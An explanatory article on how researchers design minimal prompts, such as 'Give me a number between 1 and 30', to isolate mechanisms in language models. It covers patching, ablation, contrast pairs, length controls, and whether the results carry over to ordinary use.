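# Minimal prompts for isolating mechanisms in language models, and whether they reflect ordinary behaviour

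## What a minimal prompt is and what it is meant to isolate

A minimal prompt is a request to a language model that keeps only what a researcher needs to study one process and leaves out the subject matter of real use. Researchers use such prompts to find out why a model favours some answers over others, and which of its internal parts are responsible. For example, a researcher studying how a model chooses numbers might use "Give me a number between 1 and 30" instead of "What discount should I offer a customer whose parcel came late?"

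Suppose a model repeatedly answers the discount request with 10%. It may do so because 10% is large enough to placate the customer and small enough to leave a profit, or because advice on customer service mentions that figure more often than 9% or 12%. Presentation may also matter, since a user who adds that a competitor gives 20% might get a higher answer. Inside the model, these influences are mixed together with whatever it has learned about parcels, refunds and apologies. That subject matter, with the knowledge it calls up, is the request's domain content. An ordinary prompt is the kind that users and applications send every day.

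No valid answer to the number request is more useful than another, and the prompt offers no list of options whose order could matter. Huang and Liu (2026) use the request for this reason in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. In practical tasks, such as choosing between two software tools that do the same job, the options can differ in usefulness, familiarity and presentation, which makes the source of a preference hard to isolate. The number request also lets a researcher list all thirty valid answers, follow a short answer as the model produces it, and alter the model so that the answer changes without becoming wrong.

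Some causes remain even when the prompt is minimal. Huang and Liu name learned associations, how the model splits numbers into tokens, and sensitivity to context. Familiarity still has some influence because the model was trained on text in which some numbers appear more often than others.

The number request exposes value selection, which means settling on one number, name or option when several would be acceptable. *Forty Questions* (2026) gives an example without numbers, asking for one-word answers such as a bird or a dessert. Models answer consistently enough that their answers help identify them. Ten well-chosen questions, with two answers each, gave an identification score of 81%, against 67.5% for ten random ones.

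Salience is how much an item stands out to the model, because of the prompt or training, beyond what the task requires. An item can stand out just by coming first. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of common first names, presenting every pair in both orders. A model indifferent to order would choose the first-listed name half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 82% of the time, and the other four models chose it between 51% and 57% of the time. Salience can thus be one cause of value selection, so a study of either has to account for the other.

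The method has no settled name, which makes its literature hard to search. Huang and Liu call their task a "controlled model system". *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models by the numbers they produce, describes the task in its Chinese prompt as a number choice without meaning. *DiSCo* (2026), a test of cultural preferences, has a "No Context" condition, in which the model gets a question and its options with no hint of place or culture. The term "value selection" also has a second sense. Huang, Qin and colleagues use it in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) for picking the action that best fits a given moral value, such as benevolence or security.

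### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The division into tokens matters when a prompt asks for a number. Qwen3-4B, the small open model at the centre of Huang and Liu's study, produces 17 as two tokens, 1 and then 7, so the choice between 17 and 15 comes only at the second digit.

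Before the probabilities come the logits, one raw score $z$ for each token. The model converts them by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The total cancels when one compares two tokens, so the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

A logit difference of 0 means that tokens *a* and *b* are equally likely. At 1, *a* is about 2.7 times as likely as *b*, and at 3 about twenty times. Researchers favour this measure because it detects small shifts that don't change the visible answer. It compares only two tokens, though, and a third may be more likely than either.

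Between the incoming tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-4B. At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps of a layer, with a normalisation step left out, as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

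The attention step consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, which many papers call the feed-forward network, works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on how well the stream matches the neuron's pattern, and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to that number. Because heads and neurons all add to one running sum, a researcher can calculate how much each contributed directly to a logit.

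A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chat window, is further trained to answer requests. Since base models cannot follow instructions, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) turns questions about preferences into sentences to complete, such as "My favorite animal is the". The distinction also matters for value selection. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models avoided round numbers and base models did not.

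### Changing a part to see what it does

The mechanism of a behaviour is the set of internal parts and interactions that produce it. Researchers look for a mechanism by intervening on the model while it runs. A small invented model is enough to show the main techniques. It has one attention head and one neuron of interest, and a remainder that stands for everything else.

The researcher runs this model on a contrast pair, two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. The model answers 7 to "Give me a number between 1 and 9" and 4 to "Give me a number between 1 and 8". Both answers are valid for both prompts. The measure is the logit of 7 minus the logit of 4, which is positive when the model is more likely to answer 7 than 4. If the head adds a positive amount, the neuron adds one and a half times that amount. Otherwise, the neuron adds nothing.

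| Run | Head | Neuron | Rest | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9, untouched | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +3.0 | 7 |
| 1 to 8, untouched | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 9, neuron set to zero | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 7 |
| 1 to 9, head set to zero | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 7 |
| 1 to 9, head's value from the 1-to-8 run | −1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 9, neuron pushed to −2.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
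| 1 to 9, rest set to zero | +1.0 | +1.5 | 0 | +2.5 | 7 |

Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to an average. Removing the neuron lowers the logit difference by 1.5, while removing the head lowers it by 2.5. The head adds only 1.0 directly, but the neuron stops contributing when the head is removed. The two losses add up to 4.0, more than the full logit difference of 3.0, so ablation scores can't be read as each part's share of the total.

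Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run. When the researcher puts the head's value from the 1-to-8 run into the 1-to-9 run, the answer changes to 4. The head therefore carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to switch the answer, which ablation could not reveal. In a well-known real case that Zhang and colleagues describe, Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored internal values one at a time from an undisturbed run to see which brought the answer back. Each test takes a fresh run of the model, so the computation needed grows with the number of parts tested. A short prompt with a short answer keeps that number down, which is a practical reason to use minimal prompts, apart from confounding.

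Steering changes an internal value to push the output in a chosen direction. In the invented model, forcing the neuron down to −2.0 also produces a 4. But the neuron never goes below zero on either prompt, and it contributes nothing when the model answers 4 without intervention. The researcher has found a way to control the answer, but not the reason the model normally gives it. Huang and Liu likewise caution that their own successful edits identify control points, and that how much of the model's natural behaviour these explain remains to be shown.

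A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. Zhang and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if ablating or patching everything outside it preserves the output. Here the head and the neuron on their own give 2.5 of the original 3.0, a faithfulness of 83%. On the 1-to-8 prompt, the same circuit gives −1.0 where the whole model gives −1.5, a faithfulness of only 67%. Faithfulness therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it, so a figure from minimal prompts is weak evidence by itself about faithfulness on ordinary ones.

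### The precedent in psychology

Psychologists have been making this trade since the nineteenth century. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a founder of the experimental study of memory, wanted to measure learning and forgetting, and found poetry and prose unsuitable. One line pleases by its beauty, another sets off an association, and such influences vary without any regularity. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), describes what he used in their place: about 2,300 syllables, nearly all without meaning, each a vowel between two consonants. He drew lists of them at random and learned the lists by heart to the ticking of a watch. (He tried series of numbers too, and gave them up for most purposes because they had too few basic elements.)

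He admitted that the material was "still far from ideal". Some lists were much harder than others for reasons he could barely make out, though he suspected the habits of his mother tongue. When he memorised cantos of Byron's *Don Juan* for comparison, his results varied no more than they did with the syllables. He answered the objection that nobody remembers things this way in ordinary life by saying that physicists also work with freely falling bodies and frictionless machines, which rarely or never occur in nature.

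Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, had one person spend 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and obtained a forgetting curve similar to Ebbinghaus's. But Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, found that no single function fitted all 916 data sets they collected. A power function, which drops steeply and then flattens, tended to fit best when the material was simple and people had studied it once. Straight-line forgetting was more common with complex material, although the length of the delay predicted this pattern better than complexity did.

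*Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) recounts the argument of Egon Brunswik, a mid-twentieth-century psychologist, that experiments with a few hand-picked variables often fail to isolate those variables and impose relations among them that do not occur in nature. He wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Nastase and colleagues add an example from neuroscience that resembles the study of model internals. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to bare edges in an orderly way that depends on the edge's angle, and researchers hoped to explain early vision from such responses. Later work found that the cells' tuning differs substantially under naturalistic conditions. Nastase and colleagues would keep controlled experiments but draw the hypotheses from natural behaviour.

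A result from an artificial task is usually called ecologically valid if it holds in the conditions of real use. Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for something narrower, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it indicates. Ulric Neisser used the broader sense in 1976, when he warned that an experiment may differ from everyday life in crucial ways and so miss what the researcher wanted to explain. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that psychologists now dismiss experiments as ecologically invalid without specifying any conditions. They prefer specific terms such as "cake-baking attention" or "waiting-room attention" to talk of attention in the real world. The complaint applies to language models too, because "ordinary use" is too vague to test until someone specifies the use, such as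 setting discounts, naming a child or choosing a programming language.

A reader of any study that relies on minimal prompts should therefore ask whether the prompt isolated the process and whether the result holds in ordinary use. A single phrase can prevent isolation. Blumer and colleagues point out that asking "Which item would you select first?" instead of "Which item do you prefer?" may bias a model towards the item that comes earlier in the alphabet. Even when a prompt does isolate the process, the result may not apply to ordinary use. A researcher might prove that one neuron changes a model's answer from 17 to 15, yet that neuron might play no part when a shopkeeper asks about a late parcel.

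## Writing a minimal prompt: what to remove, what to keep and what to compare

A researcher who wants to know why a model answers 10% to the late-parcel request starts by listing the possible explanations, because they determine what to delete from the prompt. The process under study might be value selection, and the rival explanations might be the model's knowledge of refunds, the influence of a competitor's figure, and a habit of quoting round percentages. If a rival explanation is missing from the list, the final prompt will probably not rule it out.

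Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, recommends writing down the plan before running the model, and marking each planned change as either a rewording or a change meant to alter the answer. A researcher who decides afterwards can keep the wording that gave the hoped-for result, which Mohammadi calls prompt hacking. A fixed plan leaves less freedom to follow up surprises, but researchers can do that in a second round of prompts.

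### Removing the scenario

Next, the researcher removes the situation around the request one piece at a time. The series below and its answers are invented.

| Stage | Prompt | Answer | Ruled out | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A competitor gives 20% off for late parcels. What discount should I offer a customer whose parcel came late? | 15% | | |
| 1 | What discount should I offer a customer whose parcel came late? | 10% | The competitor's figure | The response to a rival offer |
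| 2 | What discount should I offer a customer? | 10% | Advice about late deliveries | Any fit between discount and complaint |
| 3 | Give me a percentage between 1% and 30%. | 10% | Profit and goodwill | Any reason to prefer one answer |
| 4 | Give me a number between 1 and 30. | 17 | Habits with percentages | Habits with percentages |

The competitor's figure mattered, since the answer fell from 15% to 10% without it, but the parcel apparently didn't. At the last stage the model stops giving a round number, which suggests that it answered 10% because it tends to give round percentages. If so, the researcher has removed too much. The bare number request is useful for studying how a model arrives at 17, but it no longer triggers whatever produced 10%. Stage 3 is the better minimal prompt for a question about discounts.

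Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the model could answer 10% at both stages, by weighing the complaint at stage 1 and out of habit at stage 2. Stage 3 also adds a range that the earlier prompts lack, so two things change at once. A more careful researcher would put the range in all five prompts and record probabilities as well as answers.

### Neutral names and equally valid answers

Researchers can shorten a discount problem by deleting words, but a puzzle needs its objects and rules. They can instead keep the puzzle's structure and change the names, so that the model can't simply recall what it learned under the familiar ones. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues did this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) with BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. In the disguised version, "pick up" might become "attack", and a block that sits on another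 "craves" it. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, but its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% under fifteen sets of replacement names.

The choice of replacement names therefore affected performance. The model did worst when the names formed a coherent story of their own, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested reversible actions such as "open" and "close". When the names were random strings of letters, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld, translated the strings back, and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the disguised puzzle was in its training data, and they left the random-string set out of their analysis of the model's internals.

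*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compares three ways of renaming the terms in 35 games. Dictionary words reduced performance the most, probably because their meanings conflicted with the rules. Placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" carry no meaning but look so alike that a model may confuse them. Random strings are easier to tell apart. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that misleading symbols can reduce performance even on very simple tasks. Since any kind of name can affect the results, it makes sense to test several sets of names and report how much the results vary.

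The alternative is a task with no wrong answer, like the number request, so that accuracy and usefulness can't explain the choice. But such a task can't show how the model weighs better answers against worse ones, and a shopkeeper who asks about a discount does want the better answer. Equally valid answers are also not necessarily equally likely. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

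### Fixing the answer format

An instruction such as "Reply with one word only" makes answers easy to count and removes differences in wordiness. In a pilot for the census, ernie-4.5 appeared to be the most unusual model in content, based on a measure of how much free-form answers varied. The difference came from the length and formatting of its answers, and its one-word answers were fairly conventional. Some researchers also write the opening of the reply themselves, so that the answer comes at a known position.

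The instruction can change the answer, though. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) added a request to reply in JSON, a data format that lets software read model output. When asked to pick a word, the models said "serendipity" 41% of the time without the JSON request and 64% of the time with it. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. A request to put the word in square brackets left "serendipity" at 41%, so structure alone doesn't explain the increase. Parikh considers the most likely explanation to be training to use tools, which models call through formats like JSON.

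A one-word limit changes answers less, at least the most common ones. The share of "oak" was 94% with the limit and 95% without it. But the limit favours people with a famous one-word name. Models asked for a painter mostly said Picasso, whereas free replies led with Vincent van Gogh. The limit can also make a preference more pronounced. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), models stand in for shoppers who see Pampers nappies at different prices, and requiring a one-word answer made their choices shift more abruptly as the price changed. The researcher has to use the same format in every prompt of the series, including the original request, or the format's effect will look like an effect of the scenario.

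### Writing the contrast prompt

Stripping a prompt reduces the number of possible causes, but attributing a difference to one of them requires a contrast pair. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual recipe for activation patching, which is to change a fact or a rule while keeping the format and length of the prompt. Anything the two prompts share then can't explain a difference in output. For the same reason, the comparison won't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, however essential it is. A contrast between "1 and 30" and "1 and 40" may reveal which components respond to the upper limit, but not which ones make the model answer with a number.

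The choice of contrast determines what the researcher can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". For multiple-choice questions, that study changes either the letter of the right answer or its content. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses both substitutions that preserve the right answer and substitutions that reverse it, to distinguish attention heads that respond to subject matter from those that respond to the abstract relation.

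Li and Webb (2026) used a particularly clean design in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small models from scratch on sequences of the form [e1, a1, e2, a2, e1], where e1 and e2 are entities and a1 and a2 are their attributes. The final e1 is a query, and the right answer is a1. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" would be "friendly". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so a model couldn't rely on knowing anything about a particular entity.

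A model could solve this in two steps, first finding which pair the query belongs to and then reading the attribute stored there. To separate the steps, Li and Webb made two altered prompts. One swaps the order of the pairs, giving [e2, a2, e1, a1, e1], so Alice is still friendly but her pair now comes second. The other swaps the attributes, giving [e1, a2, e2, a1, e1], so Alice's pair still comes first but she is now tall. For each altered prompt, they copied the output of one attention head from the original run into the run on that prompt.

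| Altered prompt | Answer without copying | If the head carries the slot ("first pair") | If the head carries the content ("friendly") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs moved: Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall | friendly |
| Attributes exchanged: Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | tall | friendly |

A head that carries the slot changes the answer only when the pairs have moved, while one that carries the content does so only when the attributes have been exchanged. Exchanging only the names would not have distinguished them, because either kind of head would change the answer to "Bob friendly Alice tall Alice" from the correct "tall" to "friendly".

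The two contrasts picked out mostly different parts of the model. Moving the pairs pointed to two heads in the first layer. Exchanging the attributes pointed to heads in several later layers, the strongest in the sixth, though the outputs of these later heads also varied somewhat with the slot. These results come from models with about 90 million parameters that were trained only on this task. On another task, Li and Webb found that such models develop only part of the machinery that earlier work had identified in large language models.

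They took similar care with a task in which a model must infer whether a sequence follows the pattern ABA or ABB. The two examples in each pair followed different patterns but ended in the same token, as "4 7 4" and "7 4 4" do, so a difference at that last position had to reflect the pattern and not the token.

### Giving length its own control

The discount series has another flaw. The starting prompt is nineteen words long and the last one is eight, so a change in the answer might come from length alone. One remedy is to put eleven irrelevant words in front of the bare request, such as "The garden behind the museum is quiet on most winter mornings." If the answer stays at 17, length is an unlikely explanation. (Strictly, the researcher should match tokens, and should keep other numbers out of the padding.)

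Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, show how much such a control can matter. They tested Skills, which are instruction files that developers insert into a coding agent's prompt, on 1,000 web-development tasks. Each model worked with no Skill, with a relevant Skill, and with an irrelevant Skill whose length in bytes was within 5% of the relevant one's. Comparing the irrelevant Skill with no Skill gives the effect of length, and comparing the relevant Skill with the irrelevant one gives the effect of content. The figures are changes in the percentage of tasks solved within two attempts.

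| Model | Total change | From length | From content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The control is needed to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a longer prompt, since all four models did worse. Most of Sonnet 4's loss came from the longer prompt, and Qwen did slightly better with relevant Skills than with irrelevant ones of the same length. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the loss came mainly from the content, although their losses are small and the confidence interval for GPT-5.1's total includes zero. An irrelevant Skill also adds more than length, because it contains instructions for another framework, and part of the "length" effect may come from a model trying to follow them.

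Random text avoids that problem, and *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) uses it to study why worked examples in a prompt sometimes make a model perform worse. One theory held that the examples distort the model's internal representations. Replacing the examples with random tokens of the same length produced 14% to 79% of the same shift in representations, depending on the model. After subtracting that part, models whose representations shifted more also benefited more from the examples, the opposite of what the theory predicted. But random tokens are unlike anything a model normally receives, and it may react to their strangeness.

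When the prompts come from existing data sets, the researcher can look for pairs of equal length instead of padding. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tried this with mathematics problems, which tend to be long, and factual questions, which tend to be short. Strict matching left only 20 usable examples.

### Checking that the model still does the task

A minimal prompt can fail in a way that is easy to miss in the results. By default, Qwen3-0.6B opens a block of reasoning before it answers, so it almost never begins its reply to a request for a number with a number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that all the valid answers had a combined probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ under that setting. A researcher who looked only at the relative probabilities of the thirty numbers would still see a tidy distribution, even though the model would almost never begin its reply with any of them. The study therefore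 turned the reasoning off and excluded from its main analyses any condition in which valid answers had a combined probability below 0.10.

A model's failure to follow instructions can be mistaken for a finding. Granite, one of the models in Parikh's format study, used the requested CSV format only about 1% of the time. Naive scoring of its off-format replies made it look far more original than it was.

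For activation patching, the model's output must also differ between the two prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, keeps a pair only if the model favours the right answer on the intact prompt and that preference drops by more than 0.5 on the altered one. This filter ensures there is a difference to explain, but the resulting explanation covers only prompts on which the model already succeeded, so researchers should report how many pairs the filter removed.

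### What stripping leaves behind

Mohammadi's paper, first posted in 2024 and since revised to cover newer models, measures how much a model's answer to a simple choice depends on how the choice is presented. In the main example, which is already close to minimal, the model chooses between a five-hour flight at $200 (A) and a two-hour flight at $350 (B), and replies with one letter. Adding four invisible zero-width spaces raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely answer. Adding five blank lines lowered the same probability for Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi picked these two cases for their effect, but for three of the four models tested, extra blank lines changed the probabilities on all sixteen versions of the flight question. Repeating an identical prompt would not reveal this sensitivity, because the characters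 stay the same each time.

Neutral wording didn't help. Replacing "Flight" with "Option" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to about 0.56, an increase of 0.5 in log-odds. Putting "only" before the lower price had the intended effect in the original wording, but across 1,024 equivalent wordings it raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in the rest.

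Mohammadi uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to divide the credit for an answer among the words of a prompt. A program replaces every word with an underscore, restores the words one at a time in random order, and records how much each restoration changes the log-odds. A word's credit is the average change from restoring it, taken over many orders. For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit. The "B" in "Answer with a single letter, A or B." received the largest share of any word.

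Despite that result, the models do use the prices and travel times. These four values are only 4 of the prompt's 49 pieces, so an even division of credit would have given them 8.2%. The method also averages over prompts that consist mostly of underscores, where a lone price means little. Deleting one price or travel time from the complete prompt moved the log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, several times the credit it had received. And whenever one flight was better in some respect and worse in none, all four models chose it with a probability above 0.9. But when the choice involves a trade-off, the layout can decide the answer, so it helps to measure a few edits that shouldn't matter alongside the contrast of interest. If adding a blank line moves the answer as far as the contrast does, the contrast hasn't isolated a mechanism.

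Option order can still affect results after a prompt is stripped down, and stripping can make the problem worse. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions, Llama models favour A for the right answer, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend towards B. Without the letters, which a researcher might delete as clutter, the models put the right answer first more often. Researchers still disagree about whether models favour certain letters or certain positions, according to *GYROval* (2026). It concludes that presenting the options in different orders is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. Larger models show less of this bias, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), but worked examples in the prompt can bring it back if their right answers are unevenly spread over the letters.

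Learned associations are the hardest to remove because they are in the model, not the prompt. They are also more specific than a general preference for common words. In Parikh's census, the favourite answer was the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "carrot" was the dominant vegetable, although "potato" is a more common word. The favourite can also depend on which synonym the prompt uses. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers when the prompt asked for a gemstone, but 88% when 44 of the models were asked for "a precious stone". No neutral phrasing reveals a model's "real" preference, so researchers can't assume that a result from one wording holds for others until they have tested them.

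### Short prompts and isolated prompts

A program can shorten a prompt if brevity is the only aim. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tried this on language models, using Wikipedia passages about 39 tokens long. Their program tested deleting each token in turn, kept the shorter version if the model still produced exactly the same continuation, and repeated the process until it could delete nothing more. For Pythia-6.9B, it removed 61% of the tokens on average. It most readily deleted common function words and punctuation marks, though rarer ones often survived, and it could almost never delete the last token.

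The shortened prompts could still contain domain content that a researcher wants to exclude. One passage described an autoimmune reaction "causing the body's immune cells to", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". The program could delete "causing the body's immune cells" without changing that ending, presumably because "autoimmune" already supplied the medical knowledge. Automatic pruning of this kind keeps whatever drives the output, including domain content. Applied to the late-parcel request, it might well keep "discount" and "late" and drop the grammar. The mechanism may also differ even when the continuation stays the same, since a model's circuit for a task can change with the wording.

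A prompt that isolates a mechanism can also be long. The disguised BlocksWorld puzzles spell out every rule, and a length control adds words on purpose. A prompt is minimal when the researcher can say which explanations it excludes. "Give me a number between 1 and 30" would be a poor prompt for studying how models respond to a competitor's price, because it includes no such price.

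## Measuring which value the model selects: the number-choice task

The simplest way to find out which number a model is most likely to choose is to ask many times and count the answers. But with a hundred answers spread over thirty numbers, chance alone produces large differences between the counts. The counts also depend on the settings used to sample from the model's probabilities.

Samar Ansari avoided both problems in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by calculating the probabilities instead of sampling. The prompt was "Give me a random integer between 1 and N, inclusive", with an instruction to reply with only the number. Ansari fed the model each candidate answer and recorded how likely the model was to write it.

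### From token probabilities to answers

The probability that the model answers with the number $n$ is

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S_n} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(s_k \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})\Big)\, p(\text{end} \mid x, s)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $S_n$ is the set of spellings of $n$, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the tokens of one spelling $s$. Ansari scored two spellings of each number, one with a leading space and one without, because many models use different tokens for them. The product multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in a spelling, each given the ones before it. The last factor is the probability that the model then stops, by producing an end marker or a new line.

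"1" and "17" can't be compared without that stop factor, as a hypothetical model shows. When asked for a number between 1 and 20, the model writes one digit at a time. It starts with 1 in 80% of cases and with 7 in the rest. After a 1, it adds a 7 in 75% of cases, adds a 4 in 20%, and stops in 5%.

| Answer | Probability of writing the digits | Probability of stopping next | P(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
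| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 17 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.76 | | 0.90 |

Based on the digits alone, 1 looks like the most likely choice because every 17 and every 14 also begins with a 1. This overlap also makes the probabilities in the column add up to more than 1. Including the stop factor removes the overlap, and 17 is then the most likely choice by a wide margin.

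The last column adds up to 0.90. This total is the valid mass, the probability that the model writes a valid number and nothing else. The other 10% covers replies such as "17 is my choice". Dividing each $P(n)$ by the valid mass gives $P_{\text{cond}}(n)$, the distribution among valid answers, in which 17 has a probability of 0.60.

A distribution over valid answers can be misleading when the valid mass is low. The base version of Mistral-7B had the most uniform distribution of any model in the study, but its valid mass was 0.027, so the distribution described less than 3% of what the model would write. Ansari's cut-off of 0.10 excluded this model.

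To measure how far a distribution is from uniform, Ansari used the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P_{\text{cond}}(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. In the invented model it is 0.81, which is how much more probability 17, 14 and 7 together have than their equal shares. The maximum for $N$ numbers is $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.95 for twenty numbers and 0.967 for thirty.

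To check the calculated shares, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B. The most common answer, 15, had a share of 0.587 among the valid replies, compared with a calculated share of 0.579. This supports the method, but only for one model in one condition.

### What changed with instruction tuning

Ansari tested 18 lines of open-weight models on ranges from 1 up to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. In 15 of those lines, both the base model and its instruction-tuned version gave usable answers. Ansari gave the base models two solved examples followed by "A:", so that a number would naturally come next. For the tuned models, Ansari wrote the start of the reply, "Answer: ", and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling.

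All 15 pairs became less uniform after tuning. These five show the variety at 1 to 30:

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

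The tuned gemma-3-4b was almost as far from uniform as possible, with its probability of choosing 17 rising from 3% to 99.96%. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same probability fell from 18% to 0.04% as the model switched to 15. Across the 15 pairs, 17 became more likely in ten and less likely in five, so tuning did not give every model the same favourite. The models' favourites matched much more often on short ranges. Ansari had 33 usable sets of results from tuned models, and most of these models were measured both with and without prefilling. In 30 of the sets, the favourite from 1 to 5 was 3, and in 28, the favourite from 1 to 10 was 7. From 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, in only 13 sets.

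Tuned models were also more alike in which numbers they avoided. At 1 to 100, base models typically gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the share they would get if every number were equally likely, and tuned models gave them almost nothing. The pattern was similar at 1 to 30, but that result covers only 10 and 20 because Ansari left out the endpoints. Base models already chose the endpoints less often than other numbers, and tuned models hardly ever chose them.

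A favourite number can easily distort such comparisons. When models chose from 1 to 5, an odd number seemed about seven times as likely as an even one, but only because most models chose 3. Ansari therefore removed each model's favourite, the endpoints and all multiples of 5. After that, 1 to 100 was the only range in which a large majority of tuned models preferred odd numbers.

People have similar habits. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who found that 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. They suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, and so rule out endpoints, even numbers, multiples of 3 and the midpoint. The tuned models also avoided endpoints but not midpoints, since they chose 3, the midpoint of 1 to 5. People may also avoid round numbers, though this isn't part of Kubovy and Psotka's account. *Deterministic or probabilistic?*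 (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) mentions an informal online poll of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices. The models may have learned these habits from human-written training data, but Ansari did not test this.

### Separating the model from the sampler

A chat program can change a model's distribution before picking a token. It may divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier when that number is below 1. It may also apply top-p truncation, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95%. Either setting could make a model look more predictable than it is.

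Because Ansari had the logits, he or she could calculate the effect of 29 combinations of settings without running the models again. At temperature 1 and a range of 1 to 30, truncation at 95% added a median of 0.035 to the distance from uniform, and never more than 0.082, whereas tuning had added between 0.115 and 0.831. The concentration therefore comes mainly from the model's own probabilities. One exception was Qwen3-0.6B without prefilling at temperature 0.7. Truncation raised the share of its most common number from 58% to 80% on one computer, but only to 68% on another, because tiny rounding differences determined which numbers truncation removed.

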